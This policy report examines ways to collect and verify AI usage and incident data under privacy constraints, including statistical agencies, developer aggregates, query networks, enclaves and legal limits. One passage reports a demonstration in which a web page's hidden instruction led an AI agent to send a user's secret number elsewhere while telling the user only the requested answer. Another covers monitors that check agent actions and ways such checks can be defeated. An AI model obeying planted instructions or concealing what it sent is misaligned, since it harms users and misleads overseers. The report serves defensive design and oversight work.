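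In July 2026 Pierson and colleagues still called the service a demonstration pilot. *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI — Carefully* (Gerard 2026) reports that the program director, Lisa Mirel, spoke at a conference about the need for a path from testing privacy technology to using it. *Building the National Data Ecosystem America Deserves*, from USAFacts and the Center for Open Data Enterprise, lists building out the service among its goals for reform. For now, a government that wanted to place AI usage data with American statisticians would have to rely on the existing agencies and centers.

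### Powers to obtain company data in Britain and the EU

A statistical agency must obtain data before it can protect it. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the national statistics authority require businesses, other than small ones, to provide information it needs to produce official statistics. The authority sends a written notice, and a company that ignores it without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. In principle, the authority could ask a large AI developer for hours of use broken down by industry. A separate part of the Act lets public authorities share records with accredited researchers after removing identifying details, but it does not give those researchers access to companies' files.

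The EU revised its regulation on European statistics in late 2024. National statistical offices and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, can now require private companies to provide data they already hold, if the offices need it for European statistics and cannot readily get it another way. This power is well suited to collecting data on AI use, because developers' servers record usage automatically, while a survey would rely on thousands of customers estimating the same figures from memory.

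Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead requires large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to relevant internal data. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. To get approval from a national regulator, researchers must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep data secure, and explain how their work would improve understanding of risks to society. The company can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, so the law could matter for AI as well as social media.

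Article 40 researchers can publish findings about a named platform, not only about groups, and a regulator can open an investigation in response. Their work is therefore more useful for holding companies to account than anything a sworn Census researcher could release, but it also gives companies a stronger reason to resist.

The platforms did resist at first, over a weaker part of Article 40 that entitles researchers to data already public on a platform. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Applications for internal data opened only on October 29, 2025, twenty months after the Act came fully into force. At the end of that year, it was still too early for any study based on vetted access to internal data.

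### Enforcement needs its own records

Companies are willing to answer because the agency promises confidentiality, but that promise also prevents anyone from acting on the answers. A Census statistician who received developer E's figures from the invented industry would see that its compute could support six times the use it reported. The statistician could ask E to check its form, but could not tell a regulator that E might be hiding most of its business. If C's records pointed to a dangerous fault in its agents, the agency could not warn C's customers by name. A sworn researcher who leaked the figures to help those customers would risk prison.

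Supporters of the statistical route reply that enforcement can have a separate channel, such as the incident reports under the California and New York laws. Both states can fine a developer without the Census Bureau's files. American workplace safety has kept enforcement and statistics separate for decades. An employer must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) about a worker's death within eight hours, and OSHA inspectors can then investigate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about injuries under a pledge of confidentiality and publishes rates for each industry.

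The example supports the reply, with a caveat. Employers fill in the survey from the same injury logs that an OSHA inspector can ask to see, so an employer that fears an inspection has a reason to leave an injury out of the log, which also keeps it out of the statistics. Researchers who compared the survey with workers' compensation claims have found that it misses many injuries. AI developers would have the same incentive if the statistical agency and the regulator both relied on one internal incident database, and keeping survey answers confidential would not recover incidents that were never recorded.

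Two channels also mean two sets of forms, but the burden need not double. A regulator can send records to a statistical agency, even though the agency cannot send them back, much as the tax authorities already supply the Census Bureau. California could send its incident reports to federal statisticians, who would combine them with usage data and publish a rate for the industry. In the invented example, that rate is 0.15 incidents per million hours of use. A regulator could compare a developer with this benchmark, but only if it also had that developer's hours from a source it was allowed to use.

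The separate channel therefore answers the objection only if it collects more than incident reports. A regulator that wanted to challenge E would need its own copy of E's hours of use and compute records, under a law that let it act on them. The statistical agency could still collect the finer detail, such as which industries use AI agents and how employment changes afterwards, which a regulator seldom needs to bring a case.

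## The case for developers publishing aggregates themselves

A developer already holds its users' conversations, so it could count them by task, region or industry on its own servers and publish only the totals. Nobody would have to copy private conversations to a government system or give officials permission to read them.

Most questions about ordinary AI use are about groups of people. In Nicholas's election example, a developer could have counted the people asking about voting without showing anyone their messages. Totals would also show which kinds of work people bring to AI, whether they want advice or hand over whole tasks, and how both change from month to month.

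Besides the risks to privacy and trade secrets, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) points out that staff who review conversations may have to read distressing material, and that people send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. Anthropic had Claude read the conversations instead, using a system it called Clio until 2026 and now calls Anthropic Insights.

### How Anthropic Insights works

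Suppose a researcher wants to know what people ask Claude to do. In one conversation, a baker asks for a polite email to a café that owes her money.

1. The system draws a random sample of conversations. Claude answers the researcher's question about each one, with instructions to omit private details. For the baker, the answer might be that the user wants help writing a payment reminder. Ordinary software handles simpler questions, such as how many messages the user sent.
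2. A second program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the answers into a chosen number of groups, sometimes thousands. It assigns each answer to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
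4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. In 2024 a cheap Claude model answered the questions and a more capable one wrote the descriptions.
5. A model checks every description for details that could identify a person or a small organisation, and the system deletes the groups that fail.

The system can then arrange the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with writing assistance in general and work down to payment reminders. The analyst sees descriptions and counts but not the conversations themselves. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

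To test accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. The system placed 94% under the right topic, but only 84% in a similar test on harmful subjects. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. Automated privacy scoring detected identifying details in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that extracts private information from this kind of output.

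The system is much better at describing common behaviour than at finding rare failures. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear two or three times in a sample of 250,000, and those cases would fall below the minimum group size or be hidden in a larger group. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a month would have 1,000 such cases a month.

When Anthropic looks for misuse, it therefore runs the system without the minimum sizes or the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. It found and banned a network of automated accounts this way. They were using Claude to produce search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke its rules. The version private enough to publish would be a poor substitute for incident reports.

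### The pilot with outside researchers

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups put their own questions to the system: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May, all from people on consumer plans. METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and only from users who had agreed to let the company train on their data. Anthropic (2026) published the first results that August in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*.

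Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. Each partner wrote its questions, and Anthropic's staff helped phrase them in a form the system could use. The partners tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and revised them. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final questions on its own servers. Its staff checked every group description before handing over the results, and the partners never had access to the raw conversations.

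The agreements let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The partners could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how their drafts described its methods, and its Societal Impacts team had the final say on which data to share. The team removed or edited a small share of the groups.

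| Partner | Subject | Groups removed or edited | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people divide work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures leave out one question, which Anthropic withdrew because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groups. Anthropic shared most of the groups that described misuse, but held back those that showed how users got around its safeguards. Withholding those groups from a public release is sensible, but a security regulator would particularly want to see them and would need a confidential channel to get them.

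The Stanford researchers found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person still set the direction and Claude assisted. In Oxford's early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. METR compared the time people spent on tasks with Claude's estimates of how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. Its preliminary finding is that newer models save substantially more time than older ones.

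These results are useful, and the Stanford finding in particular suggests that regulators should not assume people use AI only for trivial work. But the results depend on Claude's judgment, and the 2024 accuracy tests covered only questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic warns against citing the test scores to support findings about a model's behaviour or a user's emotions, which the Oxford study examines.

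The pilot also showed that Claude answers a question even when a conversation contains almost no evidence for an answer. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in nearly all of them unless the question allows "nothing notable" as an answer. Claude can also exaggerate in its descriptions, for example by calling legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice".

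Anthropic's own researchers rewrite their questions over several weeks, but the partners could not, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat was an imperfect test set because it contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Anthropic therefore advises against using the open-ended groups to measure how often harm occurs. It recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, because two runs on the same data will produce different open-ended groups.

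Anthropic admits that the work was slow by an AI company's standards and took a lot of staff time. Publication came about six months after the partnerships began, even though Anthropic already knew all three groups, and only Stanford's write-up was ready by then. That is not much faster than the quickest project at a Census research data center. However, the data were more recent, at three or four months old, and researchers in Britain could take part without having lived in the United States.

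### OpenAI's Signals and research exchange

While Anthropic's partners each asked their own questions once, OpenAI asks the same questions every month and publishes the answers as OpenAI Signals. OpenAI (2026) introduced Signals in February as a regular source of data for policymakers, workers and researchers. Automated classifiers label 100,000 consumer ChatGPT messages from each month by topic, whether the message concerns work, and whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or simply expressing something. Other tables break down use by age group or rank countries and US states by messages per person. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), the current edition, came out in October under a licence that lets anyone reuse the data with credit.

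Fixed questions let readers compare one month with another. OpenAI also publishes the exact instructions it gives the classifiers, so another developer could apply them to its own messages. However, a fixed list will not reveal a use that nobody anticipated, whereas the open-ended groups in Anthropic Insights can.

OpenAI protects the figures with differential privacy. Its guide to the data lists an epsilon of 2 (a smaller epsilon means stronger protection and more noise). The guarantee applies to each message separately, so it is weaker for someone who sent hundreds. Signals excludes people under 18, users who have opted out of training, and business customers. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably understate business use, and now publishes separate enterprise figures.

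Every figure in the first Signals release was a share or a rank, so readers could not tell how many messages people had sent. Without totals, it is hard to combine companies' data. Suppose developer A in the invented industry reports that its agents spend 20% of their hours on scheduling, and D reports 40%. The simple average is 30%, but A's agents work 60 million hours and D's only 4 million, so the true share across both is about 21%. An analyst could not calculate this without the hours.

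Companies may also count different things. Anthropic's pilot counted conversations, while Signals counts messages. If someone has one 40-message conversation about coding and ten two-message conversations about other topics, coding makes up 9% of the conversations and 67% of the messages.

In June, OpenAI set up an Economic Research Exchange for studies that need more than the public tables. OpenAI (2026) offered each selected project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. The call for proposals ruled out sharing conversation data "under any circumstances". Researchers design their studies and analyse the data independently, but must coordinate publication with OpenAI, which checks for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". "Appropriate context" is a looser standard than Anthropic's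 four grounds for review, and could give OpenAI some influence over how researchers present unwelcome findings.

### The Workforce Transparency Act

Both companies publish by choice and could stop. A bill before the US Senate, S. 4476, would create a permanent place to publish such figures, but companies could still choose whether to publish them. Senator Warner introduced it on April 30, 2026, with Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina.

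Section 4 of the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) lets companies that develop or offer general-purpose AI systems, and their business customers, send aggregates to the Labor Department. The bill lists the distribution of use across broad tasks, by state or metropolitan area and by adult age range, as well as changes over time. A first submission can cover the previous two years. Data must be at least 91 days old, which protects companies from rivals but makes the figures less useful. By late October, OpenAI had published Signals data for September, which were still too recent for the Labor Department to accept.

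Section 5 bars companies from submitting personal data, trade secrets, and performance data about particular employers, customers or individuals. It also bars them from submitting anything they have promised to keep confidential, whether in a contract or in their own policies. This exclusion could remove much of what the bill is meant to collect, because business customers often negotiate confidentiality terms, and their use of AI probably reveals more about employment than consumer chats do. A developer could also exclude more data by changing its privacy policy. Section 5 exempts submissions from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records.

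Section 6 puts the Bureau of Labor Statistics in charge, in coordination with the Census Bureau. The Labor Department would publish a database and report to Congress each year. It would combine the submissions so that nobody could attribute data to a particular company, which would be hard if only two or three companies took part, since each could subtract its own figures from the totals. The department would have 180 days to write regulations and issue guidance on common formats and definitions, but companies would not have to follow the guidance.

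Section 7 forbids federal agencies to draw an adverse inference from a company's choice not to submit data, so no agency could treat developer E's silence as a sign that it was hiding something. Section 8 allows the Labor Department to seek a court order against a company that knowingly and willfully misrepresents its data, but the bill sets no fine.

These terms suit the industry. *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, among the bill's supporters. Other backers include the SCSP Action Program, SeedAI and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The Alliance for Secure AI also supports the bill. Its chief executive called it "an important first step" but added that lawmakers could not stop there.

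S. 4476 is with the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In July one of the committee's panels held a hearing on another bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the act would add questions about AI to federal surveys and encourage companies to share data voluntarily, but would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Warner himself introduced a bill in November 2025 to make large companies report AI-related layoffs. Those two bills would require disclosures from employers, while developers' participation under S. 4476 would be voluntary.

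### Who chooses the questions, the researchers and the sample

A company that publishes its own aggregates shapes the results before anyone else sees them, even if it means well. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted. OpenAI judges proposals partly by their relevance to its priority questions, and it wrote the Signals questions itself. Anthropic's pilot and the consumer series in Signals both exclude business customers, so they leave out the banks and hospitals where a failure might matter most.

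Anthropic's defence rests on its partners' contracts, which protect their right to publish unwelcome findings, and on its public release of the exact outputs the partners received. METR's study overlapped with research by Anthropic's own economists, so readers will be able to see whether the two teams disagree. Anthropic also reports that its partners pursued questions its own staff would not have thought of.

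This largely addresses the concern that a company could suppress a conclusion it disliked. Anyone who doubts Stanford's interpretation can download the same groups and argue for another. But they cannot ask a new question, add business customers to the sample, or read the conversations to see where Claude analyzed them incorrectly. The contracts protect only researchers Anthropic has accepted, and the company has not yet decided how far it can expand the program.

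A government could take several of these choices away from developers without collecting any conversations. It could specify which customers to include and require every large developer to answer the same questions each quarter, reporting total hours of use as well as percentages. Brookings's proposal for common units and federal measurement standards would do some of this. At the July hearing, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples". Developers would still do the counting, so a regulator would need some access to their records to check the results.

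## The case for sending questions to the data

A regulator can usually check a developer's counting without taking copies of its records. In the industry of five developers, calculating the overall rate of 0.15 incidents per million hours requires only two totals, incidents and hours. The regulator can send its question to every company that holds relevant records, and each company can do the calculation on its own machines and return the result. This creates no second copy of the records that someone could steal or a later government could put to a new use.

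The approach suits AI because the records are scattered and some holders are not free to hand them over. For instance, a bank may have promised its clients that their data will stay in the bank's own cloud account.

Regulators have secrets too. A test of whether a model will help make a biological weapon consists of questions that are dangerous to publish, and a developer that saw them could train its model to pass. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides' secrets. Developers spend tens of millions of dollars training their best models, so they strictly control access to the weights.

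### Queries that the data's owner approves

The simplest method is to ask permission. The non-profit OpenMined develops open-source software for this, called PySyft. The data's owner puts the real records on a secure server and gives the researcher made-up records in the same format. The researcher writes and tests code on the made-up records, then submits it with an explanation. If the owner approves, the code runs on the real records, and the researcher gets only its output.

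*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial organised by the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, online services and civil-society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand. Outside researchers asked whether the recommendation algorithm of Dailymotion, a French video site, favoured suggestive videos. The company's data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. The researchers never saw those records, but they learned that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because the data stayed with Dailymotion, the two sides also avoided a long legal review. The same set-up could run on a chatbot's logs, for instance to measure how often it gives toxic answers.

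In OpenMined's early deployments, data owners such as Dailymotion could reject any question. Beers and Toner expect many companies to be less cooperative, so they want a legal backstop. They point to the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to open internal data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

### The Sentinel network

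The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sent questions to other organisations' data on a national scale. In 2007 Congress told it to build a system that could monitor the safety of medicines in at least 100 million patients by 2012. The agency chose a network, called Sentinel, in which insurers and hospital groups keep their records behind their own firewalls, in a common format, instead of pooling them in one database. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre at the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute sends every partner the same program. Each partner runs it, reviews the output and returns summary counts for the centre to combine. By 2017 the network covered more than 200 million people, although someone who changed insurers could be counted twice because the partners did not match records across the network.

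One early question concerned dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots. After it went on sale in the US in October 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Warfarin, the older alternative, also causes bleeding, and the FDA could not tell from the reports which drug was worse because they did not include how many people were taking each. The FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare the two. In November 2012 it announced that new users of dabigatran did not seem to bleed more than new users of warfarin. Dabigatran users had 1.6 stomach or intestinal bleeds per 100,000 days of use, compared with 3.5 for warfarin users.

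An AI regulator cannot do that calculation today. But the first answer was only partly confirmed by later work. The query had not adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients, such as age. In 2014 the FDA reported an adjusted comparison of 134,000 older Medicare patients, which found more stomach and intestinal bleeding on dabigatran, though fewer strokes and deaths. A regulator that works through queries needs to be able to run further ones, and sometimes to have somebody look at the records. Sentinel's partners can check individual medical charts on the FDA's behalf, but the outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot had no equivalent.

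Such a network would be harder to build and run for AI. Insurers already used standard codes for diagnoses and prescriptions to pay bills, so Sentinel could base its common format on those codes. AI companies have no shared codes for tasks or incidents. Sentinel also has a manageable number of partners, whereas questions about business use of AI might have to reach thousands of companies, and each would need to install and maintain the software.

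### Secure enclaves

A remote query hides the owner's records from the researcher, but the owner can read the researcher's question and controls the machine that answers it. A secure enclave can hide each side's material from the other. It is a protected part of a processor that runs code on data which the machine's owner cannot read, and it works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can recognise the chip's digital signature.
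2. When the enclave starts, it creates a temporary key and encrypts everything it holds in memory.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software inside, a number that changes if anyone alters the code at all, and signs it. This signed proof of which code is running is called an attestation.
4. Each party compares the fingerprint with that of the code it agreed to, and sends its data only if they match.
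5. The enclave runs the code, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

An attestation shows which code an enclave is running, but not whether that code is safe. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Blind Evals* that an enclave running a program that copies everyone's data to an outsider would still produce a valid signature. The parties therefore have to read the code or find someone they trust to read it. They must also disable features such as remote login, which an administrator could use to change the program after signing.

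OpenMined first tried this for AI in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the two sides took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on a test and run it. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. They spent the rest of the time writing and approving the code, even though everyone was on the same call. The test used GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and five rows from a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked exposing confidential material.

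Google DeepMind has since let two organisations test a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used prompts that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in that country. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. Working inside an enclave slows these chips by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took up more of the effort.

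Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators had to take some things on trust. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code, because rewriting the model to use only open-source components was too much work. Google's own services also checked and signed the attestation. According to the paper, an enclave is safe if the cloud provider and the chipmaker are unlikely to collude against the user. Here the cloud provider was Google, and the prompts had to be hidden from Google's AI division. The arrangement guards well against prompts leaking into training data by accident, but a regulator that suspected a developer of cheating would want the enclave in somebody else's data center.

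### Secure multi-party computation

Companies can also combine secret figures without special chips. Suppose developers A, B and C are willing to tell a regulator their total number of incidents but not their individual counts, which are 6, 5 and 3.

The developers agree to keep only the last three digits of any sum, so that 1,006 counts as 6. Each developer then splits its count into three shares by picking two random numbers from 0 to 999 and choosing the third so that all three add up to the count. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two developers.

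| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count (6) | 412 | 873 | 721 |
| B's count (5) | 158 | 640 | 207 |
| C's count (3) | 934 | 255 | 814 |
| Subtotal, last three digits | 504 | 768 | 742 |

Each developer adds up the shares it holds and sends the subtotal to the regulator. The three subtotals add up to 2,014, so the combined number of incidents is 14. A has received 158 from B and 934 from C, but these numbers are random and would have been just as likely if B's and C's counts had been 0 or 400. The regulator learns nothing from the subtotals except their sum. If the developers do the same with their hours of use, the regulator gets a total of 95 million hours and can calculate a rate of about 0.15 incidents per million hours.

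In 2017 more than 100 Boston employers used this method to pool confidential payroll figures, so that the city's Women's Workforce Council could measure the pay gap between men and women. Sums are relatively easy to compute this way, but multiplying or comparing secret numbers takes extra rounds of messages. Having a language model read millions of conversations this way would be far too slow, so enclaves are much more practical for that task.

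### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A developer could give the regulator a short code calculated from its usage logs. This would commit the developer to those logs, because it could not find different logs that produce the same code. The developer could then prove that its reported hours are the sum of the log entries without showing any customer's use.

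Some claims depend on expert judgement as well as calculation. For example, whether an incident caused a serious injury may depend on a doctor's opinion of somebody's medical records. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that no general method can verify every claim of this kind in zero knowledge, even if the verifier is allowed far more time than the original calculation took. This is because the verifier may need to ask the doctor the same question, and the question contains the confidential information. They also showed that if the doctor digitally signs each answer, the developer can prove in zero knowledge that it has a genuine signed opinion supporting its claim. The doctor still sees the records, and the regulator has to trust the doctor.

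### Designs from autumn 2026

Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August, shows OpenAI staff only the category and severity of an alert. It looks for misuse across related requests, which are held either in the customer's own storage or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If OpenAI restricts an account, the customer can check its own logs and decide whether to share them in an appeal. The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review, because US law requires it to report them. The system is for business customers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

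OpenAI published a technical description on September 22. Each review can send out only a small, predefined signal, but information accumulates across reviews. If there were ten categories and four levels of severity, a single alert would reveal little about a law firm's work, but a year of alerts might show which weeks the firm spent on a hacking case. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this cumulative disclosure an open issue. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the other challenges. Every new version of the code has a new fingerprint, which somebody has to check.

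The November paper by Shiina and colleagues proposes a rule called "confine or declare". A user's data stays inside the enclave unless the system first records in a log what it is about to send, to whom and why. The user can read the log and can tell if the provider has altered it. In a demonstration, a user gave an AI agent a secret reference number and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address. The agent sent it and told the user only the opening hours, but the log showed what had been sent. A second agent then read the conversation inside the enclave and sent the provider a short report that explained the cause and left out the number. Over 723 test tasks, the declarations raised the average time per task by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds.

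A regulator investigating an incident at a bank could ask for the same kind of report, and the bank could see every word the regulator received. However, the log did not stop the leak, and it helps only if somebody reads it.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), a design from October, is meant for regulators from the start. The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment for testing AI systems before they go on sale, but does not specify how to build one. KNOX runs an AI agent inside an enclave. Before the agent starts a task, the system lists the laws that apply, the tools the agent should need and the operations it may perform. A monitor compares each action with the list and blocks anything that does not match. It produces a signed record of every action and verdict, which regulators in several countries can check without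 trusting the developer or one another. Producing this evidence adds less than 1% to the running time.

KNOX uses a language model as the judge for the legal checks. The signature shows which model produced the verdict, but a regulator would still have to decide whether that model applies data protection law correctly.

### Revealing answers, stolen keys and false records

These methods keep the inputs to a calculation secret, but an exact answer can still reveal an input through subtraction, as any published total can. Once A, B and C know that they had 14 incidents in total, A and B can subtract their combined 11 and learn that C had 3. Better encryption would not prevent this, because A and B need only the answer and their own counts. A regulator could do the same with two questions that look harmless. If it asked for the number of incidents at all five developers and then at all except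 C, it would get 15 and 12, and the difference would be C's 3.

Somebody therefore has to track the questions over time and refuse some, or add noise that makes the answers less accurate. The Census Bureau can do this for its researchers because it sees everything they take out. When the records stay with many companies, each company sees only the questions it receives. A cloud provider could approve a query about C's computing without knowing that C's customers had just answered a similar one.

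Enclaves can also fail. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* lists earlier weaknesses, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a chip's timing, and attacks that cause a chip to make errors. Manufacturers have fixed many of these. But in October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the keys that Intel chips use to sign attestations. With a stolen key, the owner of a machine could claim to have run the regulator's code while running something else.

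Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims, and Shiina and colleagues exclude side channels. These exclusions are reasonable for a bank that wants to keep its data from a cloud provider's staff, but harder to accept for a regulator that sends its question to a developer's own data center. The developer can open the server and may have a reason to do so.

The bigger problem is that a company can feed false records into a perfectly secure system. If C enters 1 instead of 3, the combined count is 12 and the shares don't reveal the error. An enclave can prove that the regulator's program ran on E's log, but the log may contain only a sixth of E's use. Beers and Toner acknowledge that a company could delete records before an audit or swap in a different model, and say that future versions might include checks against this.

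False records are a smaller risk for Sentinel than for AI monitoring. An insurer gains nothing by hiding the bleeding that another company's drug caused, and it needs accurate claims data to pay its bills. An AI developer would be answering questions about its own product. Before relying on E's answer, a regulator would need to check it by asking someone with less at stake, such as the cloud provider that rents chips to E, or by getting evidence from the chips themselves.

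## The cases for collecting less and for publishing more

A regulator that doubts developer E's figures could check them with the cloud provider that rents E its chips. Some lawyers and civil-liberties groups worry that a government able to make one company report on another's computing may go on to ask what the computing was for, and then to see the data. They want the state to hold as little of this information as possible. Other critics think confidential reporting already gives companies too much protection, and want more of the data published.

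### Searches and compelled speech

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The report would include the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, points out that the draft did not explain how anyone would determine what a model could do. A provider can get a customer's chip hours from its billing records, but it might have to inspect the customer's data to judge the model's abilities. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt data so that the provider cannot read it, and to inspect that data they would have to build a way to access it.

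Lu argues that this could violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment restricts private companies only when they act as the government's agents. Courts have drawn that line in cases about child sexual abuse images, which online services must report if found but need not look for. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files, because no law required the scanning. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider could report what it already knew about a training run. If a law made the provider search customers' data, the provider would struggle to show that it had its own business reasons for the search.

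The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that callers had none in the numbers they dialled, because they gave those numbers to the phone company. Lu puts chip hours and payment records in the same category. Encrypted training data is more like the contents of a locked briefcase, which courts have protected. The law professor Orin Kerr disagrees, and compares encryption to writing in a foreign language, which has never given a text constitutional protection. No court has settled the issue for encrypted data in the cloud.

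Lu's second argument relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose undisputed facts if doing so is not too burdensome. The date of a training run and the computing power it used would qualify, but an opinion on whether the model could help hackers might not. Lu also argues that a company forced to write decryption software would be expressing a view on privacy that contradicts its promises to customers.

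The argument about decryption software is the weakest part of the note. The court that first described code as speech later withdrew its opinion, and many courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way into the phone before the courts could decide.

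Neither argument would stop a regulator from counting chips, and Lu recommends limiting reports to objective measures like chip counts. A developer might use the First Amendment argument to challenge the state incident laws, which require it to judge whether a model's deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk.

### Conversations and customer records

An older law, the 1986 Stored Communications Act (*Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* in the U.S. Code), limits what companies may hand over voluntarily. It covers services that let the public send messages and services that store or process data for the public. With a few exceptions, these services may not knowingly disclose the contents of customers' stored communications to anyone. They may give records about a customer, such as who the customer is and when they used the service, to private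 parties but not to the government.

Lawyers on a 2026 panel agreed that many chatbots probably fall under the Act, according to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. The government appears to think so too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2026) examined a Homeland Security agent's warrant application and concluded that the agent regarded ChatGPT prompts and responses as stored communications.

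If that is right, a developer could give a regulator its total hours of use, because a total is not a record about any one customer. It would need the banks' consent, a legal order or another exception to hand over a list of the hours each named bank had used. One exception covers emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and would fit the 24-hour reports that California and New York require. That exception might not cover a report sent two weeks later, once the danger had passed, so a developer would be safer describing a user's messages in that report than quoting them. An exception for AI monitoring would have to come from Congress rather than a state.

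The government needs a warrant to compel a company to hand over messages up to 180 days old. The Act has looser rules for older messages, but in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for stored emails. It is unsettled whether the Amendment also protects chatbot conversations. An article in Best Lawyers argues that the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Chatrie*, a case about phone location data, extends to prompts. The Court found that people do not give up their privacy just because they must hand data to a company to use its service. But the article warns that the ruling alone will not protect a chat log. The Perkins Coie panel thought that users of AI agents and plug-ins might have a weaker claim, because more companies can see their data.

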